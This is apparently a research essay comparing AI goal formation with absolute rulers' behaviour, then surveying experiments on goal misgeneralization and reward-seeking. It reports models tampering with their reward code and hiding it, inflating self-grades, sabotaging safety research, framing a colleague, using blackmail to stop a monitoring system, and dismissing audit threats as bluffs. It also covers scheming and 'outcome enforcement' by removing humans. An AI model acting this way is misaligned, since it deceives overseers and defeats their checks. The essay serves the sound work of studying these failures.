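Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action's return equals the reward for the episode. The two AIs would then behave identically in training. They might differ later, because an AI that cares about one action at a time would find it very hard to seize power with a single action. A third kind of AI wants to be deployed and would give up reward for it.

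The same ambiguity exists in biology. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) points out that a "gene" can mean a molecule or an inherited trait. It would take an animal few resources to fill its cells with spare copies of its DNA, but selection doesn't favour this, because the copies produce no new animals with its traits.

### What a powerful AI might want

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sorts the models that training might produce by why they perform well. His categories overlap with those in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, and together they give four main possibilities.

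| What the AI wants | Why it scored well in training | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | The reward mostly measured what the developers wanted | An emperor who took concubines because court doctrine told him to |
| One or more proxies | The proxies went along with reward | Moulay Ismail, Fath-Ali Shah and most other rulers |
| The training reward | It was trying to score well | A fitness maximizer, with Xu Bo the nearest example |
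| Something unrelated | Scoring well was a way to gain power later | A king who has sons in order to keep his throne |

An AI with the intended goal would use its power as its developers wished. Developers today mostly aim for models that follow instructions, so such an AI would presumably hand back control when told to. The closest of Carlsmith's categories is the "training saint", which wants, for its own sake, whatever the reward was set up to measure. A training saint has the intended goal only if the developers set up the reward to measure that goal.

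Where the reward is flawed, an AI with the intended goal scores lower than it could, so training pushes against that goal. The goal could still survive, because developers don't train models to perfection. Many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. In the earlier cases, the closest parallel to developers is the Chinese court, whose officials told emperors to have many sons by many women. The Hongzhi emperor certainly understood this doctrine but kept to one wife.

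An AI that wants proxies might have many of them, each active only in certain situations. Anthropic's researchers produced a model that wanted to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. What such an AI would do with unchecked power depends heavily on which proxies it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses hunger as an example of an evolved want that is now easy to satisfy. A king's hunger is no threat to anyone once he has eaten, but his wish for rank or safety has no such stopping point, because there is always another rival or frontier. If an AI had a dozen modest wants and one open-ended want, the open-ended one would probably determine what it did with most of its power.

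A reward-seeking AI may be less dangerous than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that developers could often give such an AI everything it wants using almost no resources, since a high score is only a number. One copy would also report another copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned it a reward. Developers might detect a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control of its own reward in a sealed environment and see whether it accepts.

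With enough power, though, even a want that is easy to satisfy can be dangerous. A reward-seeker that depends on people for its score runs some risk that they will change their minds, and at some level of ability, removing them becomes the most reliable way to secure the score. Redwood Research calls this "outcome enforcement". Similarly, Mehmed III's nineteen brothers might have let him remain sultan, but he had them strangled because that was more reliable than trusting them.

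Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance that training produces a schemer at about 25 per cent, assuming developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. His main reason is that power helps with nearly every goal, so a schemer could want almost anything, whereas the other motives that lead to high scores are much more specific.

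He also gives reasons for doubt. Training may keep changing the AI's goals even if it performs well, which would defeat the purpose of scheming. A schemer must also spend effort working out why high scores serve its real aim and watching for a chance to act. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that if this reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a plain reward-seeker.

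A schemer with unchecked power would have no further reason to score well. Some rulers similarly had children as a means to something else. Ibn Saud needed tribal allies, and Fath-Ali Shah needed governors he could trust. If they had found better ways to hold their kingdoms, they would have lost that reason to have children. But the comparison doesn't help us judge how likely scheming is, because an AI can deceive the people who train it, while pretending to have children has no effect on natural selection.

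*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that such different wants can produce the same behaviour throughout training and very different behaviour afterwards. For the same reason, we could not tell from a ruler's number of children whether he wanted descendants. The paper illustrates the point with people, who differ in how much they care about status, risk, casual sex and having children. Selection favoured all of these motives in at least some of our ancestors, yet today they lead to quite different lives.

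### Do wants and objectives separate as options grow?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that humans do not literally maximize their genetic fitness, which he considers obvious. He illustrates it with a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that leads you to safe and fertile places more reliably, without making you less attractive to mates. Most people would refuse the offer, though a fitness maximizer would accept it at once.

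Soares's stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only the way humans value fitness, the future would not be very good. The best way to satisfy a want is often an extreme one, and things that normally occur together tend to stop doing so at extremes. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, one speaker says that industrial society has weakened the link between loving one's children and spreading one's genes by giving parents so many other ways to improve their children's lives. Yudkowsky and Soares made the evolution analogy a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

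The rulers' record supports Soares on this point, even though they had no modern technology. A second wife usually gave a village farmer more children, but most of Moulay Ismail's women did not increase the number of his children. He wanted the same kind of thing as the farmer, but he had so much of it that it no longer served the purpose for which selection had favoured it.

Most rulers still had more children than their subjects did. People also want children directly, so rulers with more power usually had at least a few more children. An AI that cared about its intended goal to a similar degree would devote some resources to it, but perhaps only a small part of what it could. Whether that would be a disaster depends on what the AI did with the rest. A sultan who cared more about jewels than about having descendants could leave his subjects alive, but an AI might want the land and energy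 that people need to live.

*Deprecated*, a reply to Soares that its author later withdrew, suggests that people might be poor maximizers, held back by fear or bad methods. That could describe a king who tried for sons and failed, but not the Ottoman sultans, who had hundreds of women available and deliberately kept their families small. A poor maximizer should also improve when someone shows him a better method, but Augustus already knew he could divorce Livia at any time and did not.

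### Eight billion humans

Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares is criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the score, which is the number of copies of a species' genes. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, we should find the ruins of other clever species that died out, and we don't.

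A commenter who writes as TekhneMakre answered that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that make a species numerous. In TekhneMakre's example, a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring that every member of the species has. Suppose carriers always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and that once everyone carries the gene, its combined harm cuts everyone's offspring by 20 per cent. The gene spreads through the whole population because carriers have more offspring than non-carriers at every stage. Each animal then has 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, so selection for the gene has reduced the population.

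Cannell answered that a gene like this may eventually destroy the group that carries it, which gives an advantage to groups that can suppress it. He added that his argument holds for any sensible measure, because he only needs to show that humans were not a total failure.

TekhneMakre is right about what selection mostly favours, and that is the relevant measure for a ruler, because a sultan gains nothing genetically from a larger population of people unrelated to him. Cannell's point is still some evidence against the claim that misaligned wants always lead to catastrophe, but he is describing a species of many rivals, none of whom could take everything. In an exchange about the post, he accepted that the comparison fails if one AI suddenly takes over the world. He compared that to a medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting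 world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness.

Absolute rulers are the nearest test we have of that guess, though no medieval ruler had magic. Their record makes the upper end look reasonable if "reasonably well" means leaving more descendants than an average man. If it means leaving most of the descendants they could have had, even 50 per cent looks much too high.

Cannell also argues that evolution has a safeguard. Some people consciously try to have many descendants, and if everyone else stopped reproducing, those people's genes would take over. This is probably true over many generations, but the safeguard works only if selection continues after the agents become powerful. If nobody can stop or retrain an AI, and it has no competitors, nothing replaces it with a version that has better goals.

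### Would the designer be pleased?

Katja Grace defends humanity's record on different grounds. According to Steven Byrnes (2025) in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, she and Cannell both point out that people have not died out, still want children, and may settle other planets. Grace thinks natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans might do extremely well at that.

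This may be true without being very reassuring. Survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so an AI with nearly any set of wants would also try to survive. Its success at surviving would give developers little reason to expect it to do what they hoped for, such as cure diseases.

Byrnes thinks evolution differs from AI training in too many ways to support detailed predictions, so he uses a story instead. In it, a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be about as genetically fit as possible. She can't give them that goal directly, so she gives them pain, a taste for sugar and a liking for novelty, and tests the design in Africa until it works. She then leaves, and when she returns in 2025 she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using hormones to avoid pregnancy and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games.

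The story does not settle exactly what Ev wanted, so if people replaced their DNA with some sturdier molecule, she might count it as a triumph or a disaster. Byrnes argues that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too, once their systems can invent technologies and options that nobody tested.

Part of Ev's mistake was staying away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers the objection that developers will watch their systems much more closely, but he remains mostly pessimistic about whether they can keep doing so. The absolute rulers fit the story best on this point, because hardly anyone could correct them. Murad III's mother and sister persuaded him to take more women, but they could not have forced him.

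### Evolution never adjusted a brain directly

Quintin Pope, another critic, makes probably the best objection to the analogy. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain with built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating. The brain then learns what to want during its lifetime. Pope estimates that the brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps in a twenty-year generation, at two a second, while evolution makes one. Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage, because it repeatedly adjusts the network that does the thinking.

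Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour people who valued it. Pope compares evolution's task to making a plane land at a particular airport by changing only its body shape before take-off. A language model, by contrast, learns human concepts early in training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a model has to understand helpfulness and honesty to predict human text, so those concepts are available when later training shapes its motivations.

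Modern dictators can read about natural selection, and it has not made them want more children. Evolution shaped human desires before anyone had the concept, so this shows that learning about the objective late does not create a wish to pursue it. That is weak evidence against Pope, because an AI, unlike any ruler, learns about its developers' intentions before or during the training that shapes its wants.

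Pope's objection makes the rulers an equally poor guide to how likely an AI is to acquire the intended goal and how likely it is to become a reward-seeker. A model can learn from human text what a training reward is, and what kinds of answer earn a high one, while gradient descent is still strengthening whatever works. Evolution could not favour humans who aimed at fitness, because they did not yet understand what it was. So although fitness maximizers are very rare among rulers, reward-seekers could still be common among AIs.

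Alex Turner, who is also sceptical of the analogy, holds that reward strengthens particular habits and need not become something the AI wants. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may just come to grab litter whenever it sees some. If he is right, AIs will usually end up with a collection of proxies, as humans did, but for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Pope and Byrnes both prefer to compare AI training with learning during a human lifetime. In that comparison, the training reward corresponds to the brain's own rewards, such as pleasure, relief from fear and perhaps the satisfaction of being admired. Sultan Moulay Ismail's harem supplied a great deal of what his brain rewarded, so it no longer looks like a failure to pursue the selected-for objective. People don't always pursue these rewards, and Byrnes gives his own lack of interest in taking cocaine as an example. But he thinks societies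 with more technology tend to move toward things that stimulate the brain's rewards more directly, such as ice cream, video games and fentanyl. Absolute rulers could get some of this stimulation centuries earlier by using servants and captives. Their record makes it more plausible that a powerful AI would secure more of whatever had earned reward in training, whether or not this helped anyone.

On this comparison, the most relevant rulers are men who formed their habits under constraint and then lost the constraint. A prince who grows up in a palace learns what to want there, so he is less like an AI that gains power only after training. The Ottoman sultan Ibrahim had many children soon after he left the cage, but Stalin had no more known children after defeating his rivals. Release from constraint therefore had no consistent effect, even on how many children these men had.

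### Fixed targets and bred dogs

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that evolution had no fixed target. When soot blackened English cities, selection began to favour dark moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured light ones again. "Fitness" rose both times, although the moths changed in opposite directions. He argues that humans still pursue the things selection actually favoured, such as sex, food and caring for children. People also limited their families long before modern contraception by killing or neglecting unwanted infants, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. Since developers can reward the same thing throughout training, he expects an AI to keep wanting it even more reliably than humans keep wanting what selection favoured.

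The rulers fit Sotala's description of humans well, because they kept wanting rank, sex and safety however much power they had. A reply to his post accepts most of his biology but still treats natural selection as a reasonable analogy for an AI whose wants differ from its training objective. This seems right, because an agent can keep its old wants and still disappoint whoever hoped for something else. A steady training target helps only if it is the right one, since an AI trained throughout on the same mistaken tests will learn to satisfy them very reliably.

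*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison than evolution. Breeders, like AI developers and unlike evolution, choose which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings. Over thousands of years dogs have become calmer than wolves and strongly attached to people, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Gradient descent should work better still, because it can make small, targeted changes and does not depend on useful mutations.

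Dogs are good evidence that selection can produce an agent that serves someone else's purposes. They are weaker evidence about how such an agent would use power, because no dog has ever held unchecked power. The same post imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with ideal owners, who play with them more and love them better. As far as the dogs could tell, this would satisfy what breeders selected for, but it would be terrible for us.

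*The evolution argument sucks* goes further and recommends dropping analogies. Someone who knew about the armies in a particular war would not estimate its casualties from the average of all wars, and we now have similarly direct evidence about how trained AI behaves. The post does grant that selection can produce agents whose goal is not to satisfy the criterion they were selected by. The rulers' record supports this conclusion and adds some detail about what such agents do when they have few constraints. Experiments on AI systems are much better evidence about which wants training creates, and how often.

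### Would a secure ruler have behaved differently?

An AI with unchecked power might be far more secure than any human ruler. Rivals and invaders killed many despots, and the rest grew old or ill, so fear could explain much of what they did. A ruler with nothing to fear has less reason to kill his brothers or tax his subjects into poverty. If he could make everyone rich without giving anything up, even slight goodwill might be enough to make him do it. On this view, the rulers' record is evidence of how competition affects people rather than of what people want.

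The objection is a strong reason not to read too much into the killings. Mehmed III's brothers might well have killed him if he had spared them. An AI could have similar reasons to strike first if its developers might shut it down or rivals might replace it, but an AI with no possible rivals would not.

Fear explains how rulers treated their own reproduction much less well. It does not explain why Moulay Ismail kept hundreds of women he didn't need, why the Ottoman sultans kept their daughters apart from their husbands, or why Hassanal Bolkiah of Brunei has had far fewer children than he could afford. Security may have made some of these men less cruel, but it did not make them want as many descendants as possible.

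Some rulers also kept seeking safety after the danger had largely passed. Moulay Ismail went on enlarging his army and his walls for decades after defeating the last of his rebel brothers. He may have believed he was still in danger, since a ruler can rarely be sure that he isn't. An AI might similarly be safe from everyone it knows about and still use resources to guard against threats it can't rule out.

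No human has had centuries of safety in which to think about what to do with power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on what AIs want. It predicts that culture will matter too, once AIs can remember more and communicate better. Redwood Research warns that a modest reward-seeker could acquire a more ambitious goal after deployment and pass it on to other copies of itself.

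We have no strong reason to expect long reflection to lead an agent back to the objective it was selected for. Once the Jiajing emperor had his heirs, he spent decades trying to live forever. The hopeful version of the objection also assumes that the ruler already has some goodwill. Most humans do, because humans evolved among relatives and allies whose help they needed. Soares considers it wishful thinking to expect an AI to acquire kindness and fairness in the same way, though he doesn't argue for this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Training on human text might give an AI some goodwill, but we can't infer that from the record of human rulers.

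### Many rulers, one species

All the rulers had human brains with nearly the same evolved drives. Studying seventy-six Chinese emperors is therefore closer to studying seventy-six conversations with one AI model than to running seventy-six independent tests of what selection produces. We would learn a lot about that model from the conversations, but little about what a different training process would have created.

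A simple rule of probability shows how much this matters. Suppose we start with no idea how often selection produces agents that are not fitness maximizers, and treat every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n independent cases that all turn out to be non-maximizers, the chance that the next one will be is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With 76 independent cases, the estimate is 77/78, or almost 99 per cent. If humanity counts as a single case, the whole history of absolute rule raises the estimate only from 50 per cent to 2/3, or about 67 per cent, even before we allow for the differences between evolution and training.

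The number of rulers does matter for the narrower question of how much agents with the same basic drives can differ once they have power. Hongzhi had one wife and Jiajing had 92 recorded mates, though they were uncle and nephew. No one could have predicted from a list of human drives which of them would do which. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so they should resemble each other more than two emperors do, but different instructions and memories could still lead them to use power differently.

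Other species can't add many cases, since no other animal has had anything like a sultan's control over its surroundings. AI researchers have an advantage over historians because they can train many networks from different starting points, vary the reward and what accompanies it, and see what each network pursues when the two no longer occur together.

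## Experiments in which the training signal and its correlates come apart

The earliest of these experiments used simple video games. They are dated, because the agents could do little more than run and jump, but they separate a proxy from a reward more cleanly than most later work.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, during training. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

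Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. In training, running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so training did not favor pursuing the coin, and running right was probably easier to learn. Once the coin had moved, an agent that wanted the coin would have gone to it. So would an agent that wanted reward, because reaching the coin was still the only way to get it. The result therefore supports the proxy explanation over both of these alternatives. Nothing in the game restrained the agent and nobody in it was watching, but an agent this simple has no concept of restraint or of being watched.

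An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the researchers had to check how much the coin mattered. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games more closely resembles the rulers' case. The agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed its reward. Moulay Ismail similarly kept hundreds more concubines than he needed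 to maximize his number of children.

### What moving the coin in training changed

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent that could find them anywhere.

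Human evolution had nothing like those random levels, whereas AI developers can add such cases deliberately.

But they have to know which cases to add. Everyone could see that the coin was always on the right, but nobody has a list of everything that correlates with reward when a language model does office work. Agents also keep relying on some proxies despite considerable contrary evidence. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a larger region near the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

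Rare exceptions may also reduce an agent's reward too little to matter. An agent that fails completely on one training level in a thousand can still earn 99.9 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training methods that concentrate on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, rather than on its average score. In theory, a perfect version of this approach would prevent the problem, but existing versions reduce it and don't always prevent it.

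In these games, the coin was both the training reward and the intended goal, so the results can't show whether an agent would choose the reward over the goal. Experiments on language models can test this, because the models' rewards are often flawed and the models have learned from human text what a reward is.

### Models that can change their own reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) whether a model that learns minor ways of gaming its training will go on to alter its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could earn reward by flattering a user's political views, and in a later one by changing a checklist to hide that it had not done some of the work. After training, they gave it access for the first time to the code that calculated its reward.

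The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not gone through the series never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter and not to falsify checklists made it tamper less often but did not eliminate the tampering.

Training had never rewarded the model for editing that code, so a narrow habit can't explain the 45 cases. They are evidence that it had learned something more general about gaming its tasks, possibly including a weak interest in reward. But a model that wanted reward above all else would have taken the opportunity nearly every time, and this one didn't in more than 99.8 per cent of trials. It may sometimes have failed to notice it, just as a ruler may have had hidden reasons not to have more children. The model could fully control its reward but almost nothing else.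 Denison and colleagues did not compare its behaviour with and without an observer, though the seven cover-ups suggest that it sometimes considered whether anyone would look.

Tampering is far more common when it takes no ingenuity. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models do a task and then grade their own work between 0 and 1. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended on the true quality of their work.

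A short calculation shows what a model gains by always giving itself full marks. Suppose an honest grade averages at most r, which is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. Full marks earn 1 now and remain available at every later step, so the model's future rewards are no worse for having cheated. Its gain from cheating at any step is therefore at least

1 − r

That is at least 0.8 on a task where the model's honest score would be 0.2. A model that is worse at its task gains more by lying about it.

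When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, graded its own news summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, quality was about 0.20. The models also graded their own work too highly when the grades didn't affect their reward. On summaries, the gap between grade and quality was then about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so using the grade as the reward accounts for only about two-fifths of the larger gap.

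This is weak evidence of reward-seeking, even though it looks like it. High grades earned reward, so training would have strengthened the writing of high grades whether or not the model had any concept of reward. Africa and Ting also did not vary the cues about whether anyone was checking. The experiment does show that training can quickly move a model away from the intended goal when a proxy earns more reward. The shift can be partial, since the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the sums right.

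### When cheating on code spreads to other conduct

A coding model can sometimes earn its training reward by reward hacking, which means getting its code to pass the tests without solving the intended problem.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model information about several ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these cheats worked, chosen from tasks Anthropic had used to train its real models.

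The model learned to cheat on tests, and at the same point in training it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to them. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer. When it was given the code of a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

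Training had not rewarded any of this, so neither a wish for reward nor a habit of cheating on tests explains it directly. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthened the other traits it associated with cheaters.

A further experiment supports this explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The behaviour and the reward were the same in both versions, and only the meaning of the act had changed. Evolution has no equivalent, because a gene that made a man take his neighbour's land would have spread equally well whether or not he thought he was allowed to.

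Of the candidate motivations, proxies fit the results best, if a proxy can be as broad as a type of character. The model acted in test environments and invented scenarios, where it could use tools and send messages but had no real power. After MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave it ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself. It may have been responding to the type of task rather than to whether anyone was watching, but a developer who checked only conversations would have missed the problem.

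### How far the result holds for other models

Anthropic did not release the model, so outside researchers had to use other models to repeat the experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom did so at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Cheating was easy to produce, but it spread unevenly to other misconduct.

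Most of the misconduct appeared in two of their tests. In one, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation. In the other, the model learns that the company is about to install a system that would detect misaligned AI, and has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation.

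| Model that learned to cheat | How it learned of the cheats | Average misconduct over all tests | Framed a colleague | Tried to stop the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
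| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two runs of Olmo 7B started from the same model and documents and differed only by chance, but one framed its colleague in 65 per cent of trials and the other in 39 per cent. Part of the increase in Olmo 7B's misconduct may also have been unrelated to cheating, because misconduct also rose slightly in the comparison model, which had no opportunity to cheat. In one version of the experiment, GPT-OSS 120B behaved significantly better after it learned to cheat.

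The framing scenario is the closest of these tests to a ruler's situation, because the model can gain influence at someone else's expense. But the scenario makes the temptation obvious, and a model that accepts influence offered in a story may never seek it unprompted.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes cheated while claiming in their written reasoning to be solving the problem. This was more common when training penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Those models showed less misconduct elsewhere, possibly because they had memorised the cheat without connecting it to anything else they did.

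*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found a weaker effect in an older model, GPT-4o. After training on examples of cheating on code, GPT-4o scored zero on the main measure of misalignment. It showed some misaligned behaviour on other tests, and activity increased in a part of the network that the paper associates with a toxic character. The effect may have been smaller because GPT-4o copied examples of cheating rather than discovering through reward that cheating worked.

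### Does permission really help?

Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or asking for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on models that learned from examples. In four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and learned the useful skills about as well as they did without the prompts. The prompts that worked best already produced a lot of the behaviour before training. Presumably training changes a model less when it already does what the prompt asks.

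*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) confirmed the effect in reinforcement learning with Llama-3.3-70B. It used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more willing to deceive users and help with harmful requests. Those that had permission cheated too, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

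Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model seemed convinced, as it defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs with neither documents nor permission between 0.25 and 0.36.

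So a model's statements about cheating are a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it. Jose and Stastny suggest that new documents can create an association but can't easily break an existing one. In support of this, they taught the model an unfamiliar link between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, and that link carried over once the model had learned to cheat. They used only one model and one set of tasks, and much more training on such documents might have broken the existing association.

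Inoculation has had mixed results elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, according to Jose and Stastny. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, although Anthropic has used the method to train models including Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the apparent benefit may also come from the model tying its behaviour to the wording of the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt described a loophole, and almost never when researchers removed the description. Such a model has learned when to cheat, and something in later use that resembled the training prompt might set off the cheating again.

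### The grader or the user

A model can cheat without seeking reward. Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seeking from fixed tricks, such as writing the expected answers into the code when a test is faulty. A model that has learned only such tricks will repeat them where they fit, whereas a reward-seeker will work out what the grader will reward in a new situation and do that, even if the user wants something else.

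OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for this in o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They used copies of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that was aimed purely at ability, before the model had any safety training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks might be graded or supervised as this training went on. The same happened with newer models, and in games as well as in tests of ability and conduct.

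*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of the checkpoints. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a line of hidden-looking data hints that another kind will earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the finished o3. It did so when the line used the word "reward", and increasingly when it used "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any stray text. It also worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

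The researchers also varied whether the model had reason to expect a check. The threat of an audit made some difference, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when an audit was almost certain, and also when the prompt said that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some of these cases it dismissed the threat as a bluff. The prospect of review probably had some influence, since a model indifferent to it would have had no need to explain the threat away.

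These results suggest an interest in reward, but the test was so artificial that the model may have treated it as a puzzle and decided that the hint showed what the developers really wanted. It often reasoned at length about their intentions. The model's only available action was also just to choose a number.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test of reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave each copy a different belief about what its grader rewards. One set of documents might describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, while the other set reverses these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes its grader prefers, the grader is influencing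 the model more than the users are.

The documents have to describe both parties because, in early trials, models that learned of only one party's preference assumed the others shared it. A model trying to please users might therefore also have adopted the grader's style.

The researchers measured the grader's influence by the difference

Δ = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂)

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants that style and the other party wants the opposite, and p₂ is how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. The logit of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of the behaviour. A positive Δ means that the model favours the grader's preference over the other party's.

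To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader, perhaps because that model had learned its role least well.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The relative influence of those three changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

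Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
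|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so it seems to have already assumed that graders cared about finished tasks. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could finish its work only by falsifying reports.

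This is the strongest laboratory evidence so far for reward-seeking. The late checkpoint changed its behavior almost completely when it learned that something else earned the reward. A model with the intended goal would have followed OpenAI's leadership, and one with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have behaved the same in both cases. Most rulers behaved quite differently from the late checkpoint. If a king had learned that his nephews now carried on his line instead of his sons, we would not expect him to lose interest in his sons.

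Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a neutral coding style when it thought the grader preferred that style. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the cheats the models had learned, so the models had apparently learned to act on graders' preferences more generally.

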